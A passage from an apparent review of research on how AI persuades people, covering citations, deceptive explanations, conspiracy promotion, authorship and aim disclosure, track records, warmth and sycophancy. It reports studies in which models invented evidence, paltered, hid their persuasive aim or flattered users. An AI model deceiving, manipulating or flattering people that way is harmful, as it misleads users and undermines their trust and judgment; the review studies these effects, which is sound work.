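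Alternatively, most claims may do nothing, while a larger number raises the chance of including the one that matters to a particular person. If each claim has a probability q of being that one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With an invented q of 5%, five claims succeed 23% of the time, 12 claims 46% and 37 claims 85%. Tripling the number of claims from 12 to 37 less than doubles the chance of success, because many people have already heard what they needed. The data from the contest show a similar levelling off. The researchers fitted their line to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount and the thirtieth claim adds much less than the third. The levelling off counts against the simplest version of adding up, in which every claim adds the same amount.

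Readers may also take a large number of claims as a cue that the case is strong. Petty and Cacioppo tested this in 1984 by varying the number and quality of arguments separately. Students with little at stake agreed more with nine arguments than with three, even when the arguments were weak, whereas students with a stake responded mainly to quality. The effect of such a cue could also level off, since 37 facts may not look much more impressive than 30.

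An experiment could separate the explanations by varying which facts a message contains as well as how many. Suppose a resident's main objection to the lower limit is that her journeys would take much longer. The fact that answers it is that driving 600 metres at 30 instead of 50 adds about half a minute. Four messages of equal length would then lead to different predictions about how far she moves:

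| Facts in the message | If claims add up | If one claim has to hit | If quantity is a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer to her objection | A little | A lot | A little |
| The answer and eleven other relevant facts | A lot | A lot | A lot |
| Twelve relevant facts without the answer | A lot | A little | A lot |
| The answer and eleven irrelevant facts | A little | A lot | A lot |

People probably differ, so the result might be a mixture. Petty and Cacioppo's findings suggest that the pattern in the last column would be clearest among residents who rarely drive on the street. None of the three explanations requires the facts to be true. The resident has to believe the claims for them to add up or hit, but she only has to notice them for their quantity to work as a cue.

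### Citations and explanations

An irrelevant citation can still make an answer look well supported. To test this, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had about 300 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as small bracketed numbers that displayed a web address when the reader moved the mouse over them. Some participants got addresses from a web search for the answer, while others got addresses that the program had picked at random from other people's questions.

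People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though valid citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, so the number of links, at least, did not act as a cue here.

Readers checked the citations in only about 10% of the answers that had any. Random and valid citations looked the same until readers checked them, so the advantage of valid ones must come from people who had checked at some point, or from chance. When readers checked random citations, the answers scored 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that is not statistically significant. An irrelevant citation may therefore stop helping once someone checks it. But readers chose when to check, and they may have checked the answers they already doubted.

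The statistics also appear to treat each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In addition, the experiment measured trust in an answer rather than change of opinion. It shows that people trust an answer more when it appears to be supported, but not how much that trust would add to a message's persuasive effect.

Explanations can also appear to support a claim when they don't. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI judged the headline true or false, and was wrong about half the time. Participants could then revise their rating. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw a reason written by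 GPT-3, a model from 2020.

One false headline reported that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI's deceptive explanation called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour for an abortion campaign, with stops in several cities. This detail makes the explanation sound researched, even though a bus tour would not show that the event in the headline existed.

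In a preprint of the same research, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. In both cases, the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total effect.

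The claim that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones is less secure, because the researchers compared how far people moved from their first rating. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true has little room to move when an honest AI agrees, but much more when a deceptive AI calls it false. Deceptive explanations could therefore produce larger changes without being better arguments.

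Readers caught bad logic only some of the time. Some explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if everything in the explanation were true. Readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If people respond to apparent evidence, an AI should be about as persuasive when it argues for a falsehood as when it argues against it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to a model that argued either for or against the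 theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supported the theory with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims, brought it down to 10%.

The first experiment used GPT-4o without its safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A search-enabled model checked the claims, and the table counts those it rated below 40 out of 100 as false.

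| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model was free to lie, it raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. There was no control group, but belief had fallen by only one to three points in the control groups of earlier conspiracy experiments, so drift cannot explain changes this large. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than the arguments against it and said they learned more new information from them. Arguing for the truth had an advantage only in the largest changes. Belief moved by 40 points or more in the intended direction for 16% of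 people who heard the case against their theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Telling the model to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but barely affected its ability to argue against them. The number of relevant claims stayed at about 12 or 13 per conversation in all three experiments, so a difference in quantity cannot explain the drop in persuasiveness.

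Part of the drop occurred because the model did not really try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to present accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, its effect was 64% of the standard version's. Truth can matter to persuasion even if people cannot recognise it, because a speaker who has to be accurate has fewer, and often weaker, facts to support a false theory.

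Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, arguing for the theory raised belief by 10.7 points with the unsafeguarded model, 11.5 with the standard one and 5.1 with the one told to be accurate. This remaining effect shows that accurate claims can also mislead. For example, NASA did erase the original recordings of the first moon landing, and a model can mention this without adding that copies of the broadcast survive. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering, and checking claims one by one would not catch it.

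The fourth experiment used four leading models from different companies with their normal safeguards. The instructions allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. Among the other three models, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that accuracy helped Claude, but it gives no sign that inventing more evidence makes an AI more persuasive.

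In the first experiment, people learned in a second conversation that the AI had misled them, and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The simplest explanation is that people had accepted the claims as reasons and gave up the belief when those reasons were rebutted. But learning that the AI had deceived them could also have made them doubt even its true claims. The correction also came immediately, whereas a false claim outside an experiment may go uncorrected for months.

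People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the share who would probably post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok raised that share by less than nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant, although both models had raised belief by more than 20 points. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people take more care when sharing something that may be false, because being wrong in public can damage their reputation. Nobody posted anything, so the experiment measured only intentions.

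## What readers are told about the speaker

People talking to an AI often cannot tell which of its claims are false, but they can still consider who is making them. They may know that the speaker is an expert, a machine or a campaigner, or that its last four answers were wrong. Psychologists studied the effect of such knowledge long before language models existed.

### The same article from two sources

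Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students four short articles and varied the name at the end of each. One of them, on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, carried the same text under the name of either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Of the students, 94% considered Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% considered *Pravda* trustworthy. The table shows the share of cases in which a student's opinion moved towards the article's position, minus the share in which it moved away.

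| Article | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Steel shortage | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Sale of antihistamines | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Future of cinemas | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| All four | 23.0% | 6.6% |

The overall difference was statistically significant, but it varied greatly by topic, and the main analysis included only 61 students. The figures show how often opinions changed but not by how much, so they cannot be compared with persuasive effects measured in points.

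The students learned about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84.0% of factual questions correctly after articles from trusted sources and 81.5% after articles from distrusted ones. Distrust therefore made them less willing to accept a conclusion without making them ignore the text. Four weeks later, their scepticism had faded. Hovland and Weiss suggest that the students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source.

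The experiment did not separate the effect of expertise from that of political motive, since Oppenheimer knew more about atomic power than most people and *Pravda* had an obvious political motive. It also had no version without a named source, so trusted names may have made the message more persuasive, distrusted names may have made it less persuasive, or both.

*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of research and concluded that credible sources are generally more persuasive, but that credibility can make a source less persuasive under certain conditions. In the 1981 experiment on a university exam, an expert source made much more difference to students who would not have to take the exam than to those who would.

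On Petty and Cacioppo's theory, expertise could backfire if an expert's name made people read a weak message closely enough to notice its flaws.

### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

Labeling a message as coming from an AI could make it more or less persuasive. People may see a machine as impartial and find it less embarrassing to admit a mistake to one, or they may trust it less than they would trust a person.

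In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) studied 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Each person had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief with facts and evidence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that they were talking to an AI or to an "expert", and also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

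Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy beliefs and 5 for the others. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. The researchers also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a simpler model that leaves out six terms (the label, the style and their interactions), which means that the data fit the simpler model that many times better. If the evidence were spread evenly across the six terms, it would amount to only about nine to one against each.

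A more serious problem is that "expert" does not necessarily mean a human. When the researchers asked about the conversation afterwards, 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. But suspicion could depend on how the conversation went, so this check cannot fully replace a label that everyone believed.

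Most readers believed the authorship labels in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers attributed them to an "expert AI model" trained in US policy or to a human "policy expert", or named no author.

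| Label | What readers believed about the author | Change of opinion relative to the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 94.6% thought it was an AI | – |
| None | 31% thought it was an AI, 39% a human | −0.1 points (−2.0 to 1.7) |
| Human policy expert | 89.3% thought it was a human | +1.0 points (−0.8 to 2.9) |

Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. Switching from the AI label to the human one changed what the great majority of readers believed about the author, but it changed their opinion of the policy by only about one point, a difference that could be due to chance. The interval includes an advantage of nearly three points for a human expert, almost a third of the average change. Among readers who believed the label, the estimated advantage was 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Older readers responded less favourably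 to the AI label than to the human one.

Both labels described the author as an expert, so the experiment does not show how a plain "written by AI" label would compare with "written by an expert". The messages also contained their own signs of authority. According to the preprint of the same study (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), the researchers had GPT-4o use evidence and expert endorsements, then corrected its factual errors by hand. They suggest that logical, fact-based messages are credible whoever wrote them, and that labels may therefore affect them unusually little. An AI label might reduce the persuasiveness of a personal story more, since readers would know that the AI had never had the experience.

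One experiment did find a clear advantage for a human label. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 when they thought they were talking to a person. The supposed person was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, so medical expertise cannot explain the difference.

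The researchers had expected the AI label to be more persuasive because people would see a machine as more neutral. Participants instead rated the supposed human as more neutral, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the human label's advantage. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds may have judged their partner more favorably as a result.

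Part of the advantage may also come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, for doubting that their partner was human, and excluded nobody from the AI-label group for that reason. Suspicious people may be harder to persuade. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, including them would have reduced the average fall in the human-label group from 13 points to about 9, compared with 7 in the AI-label group.

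Ballot and colleagues propose that people are more wary of AI on health matters, or that attitudes to AI had worsened since the earlier experiment. Both are possible, but nobody has tested them by giving the same labels to conversations about health and about other topics in one experiment. For policy messages and general conspiracy theories, the evidence suggests an AI label has at most a modest effect.

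### Why a label can lower ratings but not persuasion

AI labels often lower ratings in studies that ask people to judge a message or its author. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated a source as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but their view of its advice and their intention to use it did not change. In another, people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written than when the same arguments had a human label. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers doubted such headlines even when they were true or written by people.

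Someone can think less of an author and still accept the author's reasons. Suppose a resident reads the sentence about braking distances and then learns that an AI wrote it. She may think less of the author and say she would have preferred to hear from a road engineer. But if she accepts that cars need longer to stop at higher speeds, she still has the same reason to support a lower limit.

The label can also have a real effect that is too small to detect. To use invented numbers, if the label lowered her rating of the author by 10 points and each of those points were worth 0.05 points of support for the limit, her support would fall by half a point. A survey could easily detect the 10-point drop in ratings, but Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a three-point difference in opinion.

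Images differ from written arguments because a photograph is evidence only if a camera recorded a real event. Once readers learn that an AI made a picture of a flooded town, the picture no longer gives them a reason to believe the town flooded. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labels reduced belief in the claims such images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An argument about braking distances does not depend on its author in this way, at least if the reader can follow the reasoning.

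Most readers can't verify a statistic, so they have to rely on the source to some extent. They may accept statistics labelled as coming from an AI because they consider it about as reliable on such matters as a human expert. If so, the lack of a label effect is weak evidence that they ignore the source.

### Disclosing the aim

People have more reason to be cautious if they know that the speaker wants to change their opinion. Hovland and Weiss describe an earlier study of an Army film in which viewers who considered the film propaganda changed their opinions less than viewers who considered it informational. That comparison is hard to interpret because people who suspect propaganda may be harder to persuade in general.

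Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which participants learned of the aim. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot running gpt-5.6-terra. The chatbot followed the information instruction that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. That instruction also told the model to hide its aim. The researchers introduced each conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy.

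| Disclosure | What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI identity | A card saying that the partner was an AI, and a banner repeating this during the chat | 13.1 |
| AI identity and aim | The same card with the additions below, and a banner saying "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" | 6.3 |

Readers of the longer card learned which position the chatbot would defend and that it would use facts, data and expert opinions. They also saw a quote from its instructions and a warning that it had orders not to reveal its aim.

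Compared with the AI label alone, the longer disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), or about half. The AI label itself had no detectable effect, and the researchers ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. These results are directly relevant to Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI.

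The simplest explanation for the difference is that participants in this setting already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned something new from being told its aim but not from the AI label. At least 98% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

Knowing the aim also changes what a list of facts is worth as evidence. Suppose a resident wonders whether half of all the relevant facts favour a lower speed limit, or nine-tenths of them. She then hears three facts in favour. If the speaker had picked facts at random, the chance of hearing three favourable ones would be

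- 0.5³ = 12.5% if half of the facts are favourable
- 0.9³ = 72.9% if nine-tenths are favourable

The three facts are 5.8 times as likely in the second case, so they are a good sign that most of the evidence favours the limit. But a speaker who mentions only favourable facts would give three of them in either case. Hearing only favourable facts from such a speaker gives her no information about the balance of the evidence, although each fact is still a reason to support the limit. This may be why the chatbot remained persuasive even after people had read its instructions.

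Participants who knew the aim reported looking for flaws and arguing back in their heads more than those who saw only the AI label. They also found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot about five points colder, but they were not significantly angrier. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. These results are consistent with closer scrutiny, but some participants may also have reported a smaller change because they did not want to admit that a chatbot had persuaded them after a clear warning.

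The disclosure covered the chatbot's aim, its method and its instructions to hide the aim, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. All participants already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, which hints at its purpose. The additional effect may therefore have come from being told the aim explicitly, or from learning that the chatbot was hiding something.

In the conspiracy experiment with eight versions of one conversation, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds reduced the fall in belief by only about 17%. The effect may have been small because a statement that an AI will try to persuade you is less alarming than the AI's secret instructions. People who describe a conspiracy theory to an AI may also expect it to disagree.

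However, the two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the conspiracy experiment could have detected only a large difference. If this estimate was about as uncertain as the one for the version without facts, the true loss could have been more than half of the baseline effect.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) also found that a suspected motive reduced persuasion. In the study, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that developers had trained ChatGPT on data skewed towards the opposing party. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

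Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Both party warnings also reduced persuasion significantly more than a message saying that AI systems have biases in no particular direction. People therefore seem to care more about an AI's bias against them than about bias in general.

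The transcripts support the idea that warnings make people argue back. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of conversations and found that participants who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. This evidence comes from what participants wrote, so it does not depend on self-reports.

### Learning from a speaker's record

People who use the same assistant repeatedly can also judge it by its past answers, if they find out whether those answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with four experiments. Each participant answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size.

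Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. It defended the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Did participants learn the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
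|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The rates are not comparable between experiments because the fifth question differed. In the first two, it was one that participants felt unsure about. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Even so, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row talked 48% of participants out of the right answer when nobody had told them about its errors. The difference between 48% and 38% is not statistically significant, so the AI's bad record made no detectable difference without feedback.

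The instructions had warned participants that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and told them to think critically. This general warning did not protect them as well as learning about specific mistakes did.

Some participants in the third experiment received only a one-line hint from the AI, without any argument. With feedback, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. For conversations, the figures were 67% and 21%. A good record multiplied the odds of success by about five for hints and eight for conversations, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that people learn whether an adviser's answers are reliable, and that its arguments separately add to its persuasiveness.

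In the fourth experiment, the adviser was another participant in some conversations and GPT-5 in the rest. GPT-5 was much more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one (90% versus 55%), but the record made little difference for human advisers (51% versus 45%). This contrast between GPT-5 and human advisers was statistically significant.

Participants did not know which kind of adviser they had, so the results do not show that people give machines more credit for being right. Those advised by the language model nearly always recognised it as an AI, but 53% of those with a human adviser also thought theirs was an AI. Human advisers were about equally persuasive whether their partners thought they were human or AI.

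A more likely explanation is that the human advisers could not explain the right answers. They had no special knowledge of the subjects and wrote much shorter messages. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the language model. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. When an adviser explains an answer badly and it turns out to be right, that may look like luck.

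Jones and colleagues interpret their results as showing that trust in an AI starts high and falls when people see it make mistakes. In the fourth experiment, language models won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, when they had no track record, and 90% in the fifth, after a perfect record, but the increase was not significant. In the first experiment, the success rate of the adviser that was right half the time fell from 77% to 54% over the first four conversations.

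But the comparison of 83% with 90% understates how much a good record can help. Most of the first conversations involved a correct answer, which is easier to defend, whereas only half of the fifth ones did. Jones and colleagues therefore also compared the fifth conversations with first conversations in which the adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong. The language model's success rose from 74% to 90% after a perfect record and fell to 55% after a mixed one. The gain was only marginally significant in another comparison, which makes it less certain. The evidence that mistakes reduce trust is stronger than the evidence that correct answers don't increase it.

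Participants learned from feedback that an adviser was unreliable, but not why. In the first experiment, those who had seen the AI give four wrong answers considered honest error about as likely as deliberate deception, rating them 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. In fact, the researchers had instructed the AI to defend those answers and allowed it to make up information.

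## Warm, respectful and confident wording

Readers form an impression of a speaker from the wording of a message, even when they know nothing else about the speaker. An AI arguing for a lower speed limit can, without adding any facts, open with "Great question!", agree with the resident before discussing braking distances, or promise that the limit will absolutely work.

### Warmth and personal references

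Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested two such additions on 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about Harborview, an invented city that faces flooding and may build automatic flood barriers. Experts had assessed the project and recommended a budget to cover its risks, but this budget would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve it and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterward, participants answered both questions again.

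The researchers wrote the counterarguments in advance and used the same ones for everybody. They randomly varied only the presentation:

- The warm assistant praised the participant's questions and added emojis, while the neutral one did neither.
- The tailored assistant referred to the participant's job, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies from that field. The untailored one explained them directly.

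The table shows how far average confidence in the experts fell.

| | Untailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 8.2 points |

There was no control group, so only the differences between the versions are informative. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, warmth alone made the assistant 7.7 points less persuasive and tailoring alone made it 7.6 points less persuasive. If the two losses had added up, the warm and tailored assistant would have increased confidence in the experts by about 3 points (11.5 − 7.5 − 7.1 = −3.1, using the figures in the table), but it reduced confidence by 8.2 points.

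The two cues "increased" persuasion together only in the sense that the combination did much better than their separate losses would predict. It did no better than the plain assistant, and its adjusted estimate was 3.6 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

The size of the losses is uncertain, since both 95% confidence intervals run from about 1 to 14 points. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 9.5 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. When an experiment finds an effect smaller than it could reliably detect, luck has often inflated the estimate, so the true losses may well be below 7 points.

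Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations but tested none of them. Emojis may look unprofessional in a discussion of flood risk. The personal references added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. A remark about someone's hobbies may seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a neutral one, which would explain why the two cues did better together.

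The researchers also asked about two kinds of trust in the assistant. Emotional trust meant feeling secure and comfortable about relying on it. "Competent trust", despite its name, meant finding the assistant honest and unbiased. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed either kind, so there is no sign that the cues worked by changing trust.

The two kinds of trust predicted persuasion in opposite directions. Each additional point of competent trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a 3.5-point larger fall in confidence in the experts, while each point of emotional trust was associated with a 2.9-point smaller fall. The two were strongly correlated, at about 0.77, and a statistical model can easily give opposite signs to measures that overlap this much. Participants also rated their trust after making their decision, so being persuaded may have affected their trust.

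The cues made no detectable difference to the budget decision. For each version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

These results concern superficial warmth. Participants rated even the neutral assistant 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, so the experiment compared a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one. The trust marker "I understand your perspective", which is common in AI replies on ChangeMyView, might work differently from an emoji.

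Attentive listening is a more substantial form of respect, but it has not shown a clear advantage either. In the 2026 contest between AI and expert persuaders, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. They also cite an experiment in which adding high-quality, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

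### Agreement and praise

Researchers call an AI sycophantic if it tends to agree with users, flatter them and avoid challenging them. Flattery can have three effects that are easy to confuse. Suppose a resident's support for the lower speed limit is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an assistant tells her that her objections are thoughtful and correct. She may like the assistant more and feel surer of her opinion. Her opinion may also move further in the direction she already leaned, perhaps from 30 to 22. A campaign for the lower limit needs to raise her support, which is hard to do by agreeing with her.

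Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured all three with 200 people in the United States. Each participant discussed three proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of four randomly assigned versions of an assistant running on GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully when appropriate. The mildly sycophantic version had instructions to support the user and express any disagreement very gently. The strongly sycophantic version had instructions to agree even at the expense of accuracy. The default version had no such instructions.

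People liked the objective version least, rating it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They were less satisfied with it than with any other version, and trusted it less than the default. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these ratings. This may be because the default model was already agreeable, so more flattery had little further effect. It took the user's side in 72% to 80% of questions in three standard tests where 50% would be neutral.

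The effects on opinions were less clear. The table shows the share of discussions after which participants' answers had changed.

| Version | Opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence in opinion fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

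Opinions changed about equally often in every group, but about half of the changes in the objective group were away from neutral, compared with three-quarters in the default group. Participants who talked to the objective version were also more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the default (adjusted odds ratio 5.1, 95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6). But the overall comparison of the four versions was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions.

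With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed modest effects on opinion. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with a much larger sample, 3,285 people in total. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots moved people's opinions further from the middle of the scale and made people more certain of them. Chatbots that challenged people's views had the opposite effects. These chatbots were more confrontational than Naveed and Fain's objective assistant, which may also help explain the clearer results.

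Rathje and colleagues attribute the increase in extremity and certainty to a one-sided presentation of facts that support people's existing views, and people's enjoyment of the assistant to validation. If they are right, someone who becomes more opposed to the speed limit after a flattering conversation may have responded more to the statistics about longer journeys than to the compliments.

People also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This puts a persuader at a disadvantage, because people change their minds less when they suspect an AI of bias against their side. They look for a motive when an assistant disagrees with them, but don't notice that it has selected its evidence when it agrees.

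Flattery can also affect how people intend to treat others. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested this with 2,405 people in three experiments on personal conflicts. A 2025 preprint of the work describes two of the methods. In one, participants read a hypothetical dilemma and then a randomly assigned reply that either affirmed what the user had done or did not. In the other, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model.

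According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with another person. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better and more trustworthy. These replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective, so some of the effect may come from what they left out rather than from their tone.

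None of these experiments tests whether praising people while disagreeing with them helps to persuade them. The Harborview experiment came closest, but its warm assistant praised people's questions rather than their opinions. A new experiment could have an assistant give every resident the same case for the lower speed limit, but first thank a random half of them for their thoughtful objections.

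### Maximizers, boosters and hedges

Linguists distinguish several kinds of words that show how strongly a speaker is committed to a claim.

| Marker | What it expresses | Typical words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | The top of a scale | absolutely, completely, totally | "The street will be completely safe." |
| Booster | A high degree | deeply, heartily | "People here care deeply about quiet." |
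| Hedge | Caution or uncertainty | maybe, probably, in my opinion | "The street will probably be quieter." |

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) linked maximizers to the persuasiveness of AI. In the first experiment, 1,242 people took part as quiz takers or persuaders. The quiz takers answered ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and future events, and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted with either a human persuader, who earned money for success, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

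| Persuader argued for | Quiz takers followed Claude | Quiz takers followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% |

To explain Claude's lead, the researchers counted each kind of marker relative to text length. Claude used more maximizers than the human persuaders but fewer boosters and hedges. Of the three, only maximizers were associated with quiz takers following the persuader's advice. In a model that also included the other markers, word count and emotional tone, maximizers accounted for 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-percentage-point lead, or about 18%.

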